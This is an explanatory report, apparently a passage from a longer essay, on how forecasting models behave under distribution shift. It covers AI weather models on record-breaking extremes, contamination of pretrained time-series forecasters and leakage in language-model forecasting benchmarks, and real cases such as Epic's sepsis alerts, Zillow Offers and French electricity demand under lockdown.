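How HRES was scored matters a great deal. Researchers can compare forecasts with ERA5 or with HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast. HRES-fc0 comes from a newer version of ECMWF's model than ERA5 does, and has finer resolution. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues followed a common convention by scoring the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against HRES-fc0.

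Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison with the same reference for every model, a coarser 1.5-degree grid, and records from 1979 to 2019. The table shows the RMSE of two-day forecasts for records in ERA5, with the best of the three AI models in each column.

| Record | HRES against ERA5 | Best AI model against ERA5 | HRES against HRES-fc0 | Best AI model against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
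| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 1.91 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold records, the AI models beat HRES when all are scored against ERA5, but HRES beats them when all are scored against HRES-fc0. The same is true of all temperatures in 2020, records or not. So when the models share a reference, their ranking does not reverse between ordinary weather and temperature records. Scoring each model against its own reference compares 0.87 with 1.42, which puts HRES well ahead.

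The finding on wind is more robust. HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on observed wind records at all three lead times tested, whether the reference was ERA5 or HRES-fc0, even though the AI models had smaller errors over all wind speeds in ERA5. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues kept only the cases in which both HRES and an AI model predicted a wind record, the AI models did better against ERA5, and the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed. HRES's advantage on wind is therefore secure only when cases are selected because a record was observed.

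The claim that these AI models predict too few records also holds as a description of their output. FuXi predicted 1,096 wind records two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, while HRES predicted 4,438 and 4,681. ERA5 contained 2,676 and HRES-fc0 5,096. Averaging would produce a sharp decline with lead time, because the average moves closer to normal weather as uncertainty grows. Whatever the cause, a warning system that required FuXi's ten-day forecast to exceed the record would almost never issue a warning.

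In the original temperature comparison, Zhang and colleagues also scored the operational version of GraphCast against HRES-fc0, the reference on which its developers had fine-tuned it, and HRES still scored better. The repeated comparison did not include that version, so this result remains unanswered.

### Ensembles tested on the records of 2022

Probabilistic AI models, which forecast a range of outcomes, can assign some probability to a record even when their average forecast is below it. Zhang and colleagues wrote in their paper that such models probably have similar trouble extrapolating. In slides from May 2026, they said that they had tested only single-forecast models and were still evaluating probabilistic ones. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), the Uppsala researcher Leonardo Olivetti called the three tested models an "older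 generation".

Both October papers use scores that include every case, with or without a record. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is lowest at q = p, so exaggerating the probability makes the expected score worse. A second score, the threshold-weighted CRPS (continuous ranked probability score), adds up the Brier scores for every threshold from the record r upwards:

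∫ᵣ^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and the term 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if the observed value x is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. This score, called the tail score below, also reflects how much the record is broken by.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. The AI ensembles were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, Google's WeatherNext 2, and GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. They tested forecasts over land in 2022, two to ten days ahead, using ERA5 as the main reference.

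The AI models' tail scores were 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat records two days ahead, and 34% to 41% better for cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind records two days ahead, three of the models scored 16% to 19% better than the ensemble, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse.

The team then raised the threshold by multiples of the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's local extreme. At two standard deviations beyond the heat record, the AI models' advantage in two-day forecasts grew to between 55% and 62%. In ten-day wind forecasts at that threshold, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 fell about 5% behind the physics-based ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead.

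The heat result is weak evidence that WeatherNext 2 can predict unprecedented heat. About 99% of its improvement at the record threshold came from cases in which no record occurred. When heat records did occur, the score for its whole forecast distribution was 3% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble. At two units beyond the record it was 18% worse, although there were only 28 such cases. The physics-based ensemble had predicted heat this extreme about eight times too often, so much of WeatherNext 2's advantage came from giving fewer false alarms, which is still useful. The evidence for cold is stronger. At two units beyond the cold record, WeatherNext 2's average tail score on the records that occurred was 0.38 °C, against 0.74 °C for the physics-based ensemble (lower is better).

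The results again depended on the reference dataset. When scored against HRES-fc0, the three AI models that start from ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the heat record itself, and mostly did better only at thresholds above it.

### Missed heat records and weather stations

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, by a team based mainly at Leipzig University, tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational form of GenCast. The study used the finer 0.25-degree grid and forecasts up to five days ahead for 2022, with HRES-fc0 as the main reference. It also included ECMWF's ensemble with a routine statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw forecasts.

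| Ensemble | Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | baseline | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% better | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% better | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | 9–17% |

The noon temperature in London on 19 July 2022 was higher than all 50 raw ECMWF forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier. The AI models, particularly WeatherGen, still assigned a substantial probability to temperatures close to the observed one.

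The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, so most of the raw ensemble's misses came from errors that a simple correction can fix. But the correction also made the ensemble predict about 39% more heat records than occurred, while the AI models' totals were within about 6% of the actual number.

With ERA5 as the reference, most of the AI models' advantage disappeared, and ECMWF's raw ensemble had a better Brier score for heat records three days ahead. The two references contain different sets of records. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 and HRES-fc0 had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern in 2020, clearly beating ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5 and losing when scored against HRES-fc0. A model apparently learns the quirks of its training data, which improves its score when the same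 dataset is used as the reference.

Weather stations provide the best evidence that the AI advantage on heat is real. They offer a more independent comparison, although both references draw on their measurements. The Leipzig team used 5,778 stations, each with its own records. For heat records, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the raw ECMWF ensemble's 72 hours ahead and 19% better 84 hours ahead. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. All of these systems still often missed local records. About half of the station records were above every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's.

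### Whether the test events were new to the models

The training data of all four AI models in *Beyond the record* end between 2018 and 2021, before the 2022 events. The study's records run to 2021 but cover only midnight and noon UTC. A new heat record therefore exceeded every earlier ERA5 value for that place and month at those two hours, but the training data may contain higher values from other times of day. WeatherNext 2's developers also fine-tuned it on HRES-fc0, which may contain higher values too.

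The Leipzig test is less strict because it defines records against data ending in 2017. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the archived 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. If the Leipzig team used the same version, some of its "records" were no hotter than days from 2018 to 2021 that were already in the model's training data. The Leipzig paper does not give the training period for either AI model, so the number of such cases is unknown.

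The first study had a similar problem. GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 came from a version trained on data up to 2019, but the operational version was fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. This overlap should have helped GraphCast, so it cannot explain why HRES did better.

A value that is new for one place may be familiar to a model trained on the whole world. Before the Dubai flood, for example, the training data already included heavy rain from similar storms elsewhere. A local record is therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than the cyclone experiment, which removed the strongest tropical storms everywhere from the training data. The October papers are evidence against the general claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records, at least for temperature, but neither tested cyclones or rainfall. The Leipzig team says its results do not rule out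 limits to extrapolation. None of the three record studies sorted its cases by how closely they resembled training cases from other regions. Doing so would help separate the effect of unfamiliar weather from the effect of choosing extreme outcomes.

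## Pretrained forecasters whose training data is unknown

Researchers can judge whether a hot day was new to a weather model by comparing it with the years in the model's training data. Users of pretrained forecasters, such as the two models tested on road traffic, often cannot make this kind of comparison. If the developers only partly describe the training data, users cannot tell whether an input is unlike that data, and researchers cannot tell whether a test series is new to the model.

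### Forecasting from the recent past alone

A conventional forecaster for the ice-cream kiosk would fit its parameters to the kiosk's own sales. A pretrained model such as Chronos or TimesFM keeps its parameters fixed, and all it receives about the kiosk is a window of recent sales. The first version of Chronos continues a series much as a language model continues a text:

1. It rescales the values in the window.
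2. It replaces each value with the nearest level on a fixed list.
3. A neural network computes the probability of each level as the next value.
4. The model draws one level at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the series. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it reaches the end of the forecast period.

Running this 100 times gives 100 possible futures, and their spread gives a prediction interval. If the window contains three weeks of sales with a peak every Saturday, the model will probably forecast another Saturday peak, because many series in its training collection also have a weekly pattern.

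A pretrained forecaster's parameters depend on how series in its training collection usually continued, and a new series may continue differently. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a paper on choosing the size of cloud servers, argues that such a model has no fitted parameters to become outdated when a server's workload changes, but this is true only of parameters fitted to that server.

The earlier distance measures all need the training data because they compare an input with the training cases or with statistics computed from them. Without that data, a user can still measure how far today's window is from the kiosk's own past windows. This shows whether the kiosk's sales have changed, but the new pattern may be common elsewhere in the training collection, as heavy rain was in the training data of the weather models that forecast the Dubai storm.

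### Test series already in the training collection

Contamination means that test data, or copies of them, were in the training data. A low error may then come from memorised outcomes, so it is no longer evidence of accuracy on new series. Bishi and colleagues warn that public training collections contain exact copies of standard benchmarks.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traces the datasets used for 22 pretrained forecasters. Of the 401 datasets it identifies, only 6% had never appeared in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. Teams often tested their models on datasets that other teams had used for training.

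Overlaps between training and test data are hard to find because people rename, rescale and resample datasets. For example, Elecdemand is part of the Australian Electricity Demand dataset with its values divided by 1,000. A search for identical numbers would miss the match, but a model that standardises each window receives exactly the same input from both.

Even a small overlap between training and test data can matter a great deal. Meyer and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of two versions of Moirai, another pretrained forecaster, one trained on 0.1% of the test data and the other on none of it. Their average percentage errors on five-minute readings from Seattle road sensors, at a medium horizon, were as follows:

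| Model size | With overlap | Without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 75% | 77% |
| Medium | 42% | 83% |
| Large | 33% | 85% |

The larger models gained far more, which is consistent with their greater capacity to memorise. But the two versions also differed in the rest of their training data, and the version with overlap did worse on Shenzhen taxi data at the same horizon. Across all the tests, Meyer and colleagues report an average advantage of 8 percentage points for short horizons and 29 for long ones. These averages are doubtful because their source table has the same six pairs of figures for two different datasets.

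### Leakage through related series

A test can be compromised even if the model never trained on the test series. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a pretrained model would have forecast passenger numbers at Chicago's Clark and Lake station during the collapse of 2020. If the training collection includes 2020 data from the London or Madrid metro, the model has already learned from the same shock, which a forecaster in March 2020 could not have done.

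Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment on public transport in Madrid that withheld all metro data from training. The average error for the metro was 439 when the training data for buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% less, when that data also covered the test period.

The team then tested whether the effect holds in a more mixed collection. They trained small neural networks on 484 series, including seven stock indices not used in the test, such as Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei. The stock data ended in December 2019 for the first version and December 2020 for the second. Both versions forecast the American S&P 500 index, which was in neither version's training data, through 2020. Up to 1 May, which covers the crash, the average error was 217 points for the first version and 190 for the second, and the second did better in eight of ten runs. After 1 May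 the two did equally well on average.

The gap is small compared with the variation between runs, and each run's settings were tuned separately, so its exact size is uncertain. Its direction is a problem for anyone who uses COVID-19 to test forecasters under unfamiliar conditions, because most models trained after 2020 have probably learned from data the pandemic affected.

Meyer and colleagues therefore propose testing on new data that begin after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) lists two platforms, TS-Arena and Impermanent, that test models live, using forecasts registered in advance or data that keep arriving. Such tests rule out leakage from the future, but they can't show how a model handles an unusual event until one occurs.

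### Auditing a model from outside

If the training data are secret, an auditor can still look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Low error alone is a poor sign, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast even for a model that has never seen it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, instead train the model briefly on the suspect dataset and measure how efficiently it adapts:

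efficiency = (relative fall in error) / (distance the parameters moved)

The method assumes that a model needs only small adjustments to fit data it was trained on. Efficiency is the fractional drop in error divided by the distance the parameters move. If the error falls by 40% while the parameters move 2 units, the efficiency is 0.2. If the error falls by 20% and the parameters move 4 units, it is 0.05. Easy datasets also give high values, so the method compares the result with those of four reference models that were never trained on time-series collections.

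The team audited six pretrained forecasters on 137 datasets. The best version of the audit had a balanced accuracy of 0.603, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect audit gives 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of contaminated datasets the audit flags and the share of clean ones it clears. If the audit cleared every clean dataset, a score of 0.603 would mean it flagged only about a fifth of the contaminated ones. The contamination labels were also imperfect, since they came from the developers' own documentation.

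The audit cleared 97% of cases on 50 datasets collected after the models' release. This shows that it produces few false positives, but an audit that rarely flags any model would also pass this check. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a test series was new to the model.

### Cloud workloads

Cloud companies want to forecast demand for computing so that they can start servers before they need them. Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, tested six pretrained models on requests to four Huawei data centres, data that none of the models had trained on. They compared the models with a seasonal copy, which repeats the last 24 hours.

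The table shows errors for forecasts of the next eight hours. The score is the average absolute error divided by the seasonal copy's error within the input window, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 | Centre 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal copy | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| VisionTS | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| TTM | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Moirai | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
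| Chronos | 5.6 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| TimesFM | 5.8 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Mamba4Cast | 5.6 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The seasonal copy also beat all six models at the two other horizons, 2.5 and 28 hours. VisionTS came closest because its forecasts were nearly the same as the seasonal copy, with a median correlation of 0.9992 between the two at the first data centre. Moirai's forecasts could be erratic. In one case they were reasonable at one time step, chaotic five minutes later and reasonable again five minutes after that.

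The comparison favoured the seasonal copy in one respect. The copy had the daily cycle built in, while the models had to infer it from 520 five-minute readings, or about 43 hours of data. Toner and colleagues also used the smallest versions of Chronos and Moirai.

Newer models seem to do better. *CloudCons* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and others on workloads from Huawei, Microsoft and Google. Without retraining, the pretrained models forecast more accurately than standard statistical methods and than neural networks trained on the workloads. The statistical methods did not include the seasonal copy, so this result does not directly overturn the earlier one. *CloudCons* also used the forecasts to decide how to pack virtual machines onto fewer physical servers, and more accurate forecasts did not necessarily lead to better decisions.

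### Traffic between free flow and congestion

A forecaster's average error over all hours can hide large errors in the hours that matter most to users. The workshop paper *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts traffic forecasts into three regimes: free flow, where every speed in the forecast period was above 55 mph; congestion, where every speed was below 25 mph; and transition, which covers all other periods.

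They tested two versions of Chronos and one of Moirai on congestion-prone road sensors in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Their baseline drew 100 values from the speeds that had followed the current speed at the same sensor in the past. The table shows the average absolute error in mph and the coverage of 90% prediction intervals for forecasts an hour ahead.

| Forecaster and region | Error, all periods | Error, transitions | Coverage, transitions |
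|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models, Los Angeles | 5.8–6.2 | 9.7–10.0 | 68–80% |
| Historical lookup, Los Angeles | 12.9 | 9.5 | 82% |
| Pretrained models, Bay Area | 3.0–3.1 | 11.0–11.3 | 55–72% |
| Historical lookup, Bay Area | 3.1 | 11.1 | 82% |

In the Bay Area, the error in free flow was about 1.3 mph. The overall average error was near 3 mph, so transitions must have made up less than a fifth of the cases.

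Coverage was low partly because the pretrained models typically produced forecasts with one peak between two likely speeds. Suppose a road at the edge of the morning rush is equally likely to be moving at 65 or 15 mph an hour from now. Any single forecast between those speeds has an expected error of 25 mph. An interval from 30 to 50 mph contains neither outcome, and widening it moderately would not help. Adaptive conformal inference, which widens intervals after misses, raised coverage in transitions by only 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points.

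Wang and colleagues had more success replacing some of each model's 100 sampled futures with draws from the sensor's own history. This raised the worst model's coverage from 55% to 71%, but intervals became roughly 50% to 80% wider across the tests. The method also requires past data from the same sensor, so it would not help on a new road.

The test has the same problem as the tests on record-breaking weather, because it sorts cases by their outcome. Even a perfect 90% interval can leave out a traffic jam that has a 5% chance of forming, and the interval's coverage would then be zero among the hours when the jam formed. Some loss of accuracy in transitions is therefore unavoidable, and the lookup's similar errors there support this. But the lookup's higher coverage shows that the models' intervals could have been better.

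Contamination cannot easily explain the failure either. The data come from standard benchmarks and date from 2012 and 2017, so the models may have trained on them, but that should have reduced their errors. Transitions are also familiar events that happen on most working days, so a measure of distance from the training data would probably not have flagged them.

### Fine-tuning on the new series

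Developers who have some history of the new series can fine-tune a pretrained model by continuing its training on that history. However, the model may fit accidental features of a short or outdated record. In *TimeRFT*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small version of Moirai on eight datasets and tested it on the latest part of each. The table shows its mean squared error on four of these datasets after ordinary fine-tuning on different shares of the available history. Units differ between rows.

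| Dataset | No fine-tuning | 5% of history | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European electricity load | 22.8 | 16.1 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Seattle traffic | 4.19 | 3.00 | 2.61 | 2.54 | 2.42 |
| Weather in Jena | 9.89 | 9.31 | 10.25 | 9.93 | 9.16 |
| BOOMLET, software monitoring | 2.32 | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.30 |

Fine-tuning greatly reduced the error on the electricity and traffic datasets, but it did little for the other two and sometimes made their forecasts worse. By mean absolute error, the fine-tuned model's Jena forecasts were worse than the original model's at every amount of fine-tuning data.

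The paper's own method, TimeRFT, uses reinforcement learning. The model generates eight forecasts for each training window, and TimeRFT rewards each one for being close to the outcome and for fluctuating similarly. Training then makes the better forecasts more probable. TimeRFT also skips windows that the model already forecasts easily or that are far beyond its ability. Its squared error was about 10% lower on average than that of ordinary fine-tuning. With all the data, it reached 3.8 for electricity and 9.0 for Jena.

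Both methods also helped on related series that the model had not been tuned on. After the model was tuned on one group of Seattle sensors, its squared error on another group fell from 9.2 to 5.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 4.6 with TimeRFT. These shifts are fairly mild, and the study did not measure how far the test periods differed from the history. It therefore cannot show whether fine-tuning would help or harm after an abrupt change such as a pandemic.

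### Language models and the knowledge cutoff

Language models can also forecast events, such as whether a minister will resign by June. Their training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Only questions about events after the cutoff can test forecasting, because a model may recall the answers to earlier ones from its training text.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates such questions automatically from each day's news. The version in the paper has 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions, drawn from outlets such as CNN and NPR between January 2020 and December 2024. That is about 17 questions a day, enough to track a model's accuracy from before its training cutoff to long after it. Training text that runs past 2024 may include the answers, so testing models trained on it requires the newer questions that the benchmark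 keeps adding.

Some researchers have claimed that language models match or beat human forecasters. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) urge caution about such claims for two reasons. The first is temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. For example, if a researcher in October asks a model with web search to forecast an event from May, the search may return an article that reports the result. Restricting the search to pages first published before May doesn't fully solve this, because a page may have been updated since.

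The choice of questions can also reveal answers. A program that writes questions from news reports produces questions about a minister's resignation mostly when resignation is in the news. A model could then score well by favouring dramatic outcomes, but this strategy would fail on questions written before the events.

The second reason is that a test score may not carry over to real forecasting. For example, if 40 of 100 questions depend on who wins one election, a model gets all 40 right by guessing the winner. Much of its score then comes from a single guess, which makes the score weaker evidence than it looks.

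### Stale knowledge or a changed world

A model's accuracy can drop suddenly at its training cutoff because it can no longer recall outcomes, and this drop doesn't measure its forecasting ability. If accuracy keeps falling in later months, the cause may be stale knowledge, harder questions, or a change in how events unfold.

Suppose a model's training text ends in June, and in October someone asks whether a town council will approve a new stadium. If voters replaced half the council in August, the model's knowledge of the council is stale, but a news article about the election could correct it. Concept shift is a change in how the evidence relates to the outcome, as would happen if the council had always followed its finance committee's advice but stopped in September. An article reporting that the committee supports the stadium would then make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

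Researchers can partly separate these causes by testing the same questions with and without recent articles. Daily Oracle's open-book setting supplies articles from a news collection. If the articles restore the lost accuracy, stale knowledge was probably the main cause. Researchers can also give the same questions to two otherwise similar models with different training cutoffs. If only the model with the earlier cutoff loses accuracy, harder questions alone don't explain the decline. If both models lose accuracy even with recent articles, the events may have become less predictable or begun to follow a different pattern, and researchers need further outcomes to tell which.

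## Forecasts acted on in hospitals, housing and electricity supply

Forecast errors cause harm when people act on the forecasts, such as by evacuating late because a weather model understated a storm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nurses answered sepsis alerts, a property company bought thousands of homes and electricity suppliers scheduled power plants, all using forecasts built on earlier data. Distribution shift could plausibly explain the errors in all three cases, but the evidence for it is much stronger for electricity than for the other two.

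### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical software company Epic Systems, to identify patients at risk. The original version is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of predictors into a risk score. When a patient's score reaches a threshold, the software alerts the staff.

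*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted these alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
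| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the earlier 953 alerts a day would have come from only 14% of the 6,634 remaining patients, so the cancellations alone cannot explain a rise to 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have had another cause, such as the arrival of COVID-19 patients.

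The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and attribute them to distribution shift, saying the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. If the model could not tell a viral fever from a bacterial one, this was a concept shift.

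The chair of the committee that switched the model off co-wrote the letter, so the account is first-hand but not independent. The letter gives no accuracy figures, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy either. Some alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger but given the wrong cause, since more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. There is good evidence that the number of alerts changed, but little that the model became less accurate. Nobody measured whether the extra alerts or the pause harmed patients.

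### Poor accuracy before the pandemic

A separate study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), had found the same model inaccurate on patients from 2018 and 2019. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

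Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model flagged nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores calculated after the clinician intervened, because a warning is of little use once treatment has begun. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

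Anyone who compared Epic's figures with accuracy during the pandemic would therefore have blamed the pandemic for a weakness that predated it. To measure shift, researchers have to apply the same model and outcome definition to two periods. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* did this with a sepsis model for intensive care trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than expected from its results on the earlier patients.

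### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits between August 2023 and March 2025. To make the results comparable, they set each health system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

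| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The revised model was more accurate than the original at every site. The original's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases.

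Every site had fine-tuned the model on its own records, so these differences do not show that Michigan's patients were unfamiliar to it. Wong and colleagues suggest that Michigan and Oregon had more complex patients and more sepsis that began in hospital, which is harder to predict. The original model had a similar weakness. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

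The 2021 findings are still relevant because, according to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were using the original model in August 2025. The revised model still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

### Zillow's home-buying business

The US property website Zillow started a business called Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy, renovate and resell homes. Each purchase depended on a forecast of the home's resale price months later. In November 2021 the company announced that it would close the business. Zillow Group (2021) quotes its chief executive, Rich Barton, as saying that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

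Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought some for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down equaled about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, or 8% of the roughly $387,000 in average revenue per home sold. Zillow expected to lose another $240 to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, and planned to cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 jobs.

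The write-down is an estimate, because it compares purchase prices with newer forecasts instead of completed sales, but it is strong evidence that Zillow believed it had overpaid.

Distribution shift is a plausible cause. Home prices had soared, and a model trained on calmer years would have had few comparable periods to learn from. The Truth About Mortgage's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down Because It Can't Forecast Future Home Prices* reports that Zillow listed COVID-19 and a supply-demand imbalance among its reasons in its letter to shareholders. But Barton's statement would also be true if home prices were always hard to predict that far ahead. Zillow's results announcement gives no forecast errors, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model had become less accurate.

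### Other explanations for Zillow's losses

Sellers' choices could have caused losses even if the forecasts were right on average. Suppose three homes are each worth $300,000, and the buyer's forecasts lead it to offer $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000, which average to the correct value. If the owners know what their homes are worth, only those offered $300,000 and $320,000 accept, and the buyer overpays by an average of $10,000 per home bought. Larger forecast errors increase this loss, with or without a distribution shift.

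The loss may also have come partly from a business decision about pricing. A company that wants to grow quickly may offer more than its model recommends to win more homes. Zillow bought about three times as many homes as it sold that quarter, which could reflect a push for growth, a backlog of unsold homes or both.

Limits on renovation capacity contributed to Zillow's difficulties, but delays alone do not explain why it expected to sell homes for less than it had paid. When the company stopped signing new purchase contracts in October 2021, it blamed a renovation backlog and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Zillow also attributed low third-quarter revenue from homes, $1.2 billion against an expected $1.45 billion, mainly to limits on renovation and resale. Delays also make forecasting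 harder, because if a home takes nine months to sell instead of six, its price must be predicted further ahead.

ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds the large amount of capital the business required as a reason for its failure. These explanations are compatible. To separate them, an analyst would need the forecast, the offer and the seller's response for every home, including those whose owners refused the offer. The evidence for distribution shift is therefore much weaker than the evidence that Zillow overpaid.

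### Electricity demand under lockdown

Electricity suppliers have to match production to demand and can store little, so they schedule power plants using demand forecasts. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured how lockdown affected these forecasts. They worked at EDF, France's main electricity supplier, whose leading forecasting tool is a generalised additive model. This model adds up a separate curve for each predictor:

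ŷ = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

A model trained on data from January 2012 to August 2019 forecast electricity demand using inputs that included temperature, the type of day, the time of year, and demand one day and one week earlier. Its average error was 1.39% of demand between September 2019 and mid-March 2020. In the first month of the Covid-19 lockdown, the error rose to 4.83%, and EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

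This is much better evidence of distribution shift than the hospital and housing cases, because the model and the error measure stayed the same. The team also used recorded temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so poor weather forecasts cannot have caused the increase.

Lockdown changed how one day's electricity demand related to the next day's. Suppose demand is normally 60 gigawatts on weekdays and 54 at weekends, but 54 every day under lockdown. A model trained on normal weeks adds 11% to Sunday's demand to predict Monday's, so it predicts 60, which is too high. It subtracts 10% from Friday's demand to predict Saturday's, so it predicts 48.6, which is too low. In France, demand on every day of the week came to resemble a Saturday's. When Obst and colleagues updated their model on lockdown data, it gave the previous day's demand less weight on Mondays and more on Saturdays.

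Measuring how far the inputs were from the training data would probably have given no warning on the first day, because the date and temperature were ordinary and the earlier demand figures dated from before the change. As at the Chicago train station, the model had no input for whether people were staying at home.

Demand forecasts in the United States were also too high. Invenia's *Impacts of statewide lockdowns on the United States power grid* (2020) found that three grid operators, in the Midwest, the mid-Atlantic region and New York, predicted too steep a rise in demand towards the morning peak. The *State of the Markets 2020 Report* (2021) from FERC, the federal energy regulator, confirms that morning demand rose more gradually than usual. A fourth operator, in the central United States, seemed less affected until the week of 20 April, when its forecasts became too high at all hours.

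These errors made it harder to run the grid but did not necessarily threaten supply. California's grid operator, CAISO (2020), reported that the stay-at-home order had not affected reliability. Obst and colleagues say that poor forecasts are expensive for producers and grid operators, but do not estimate what the 2020 errors cost.

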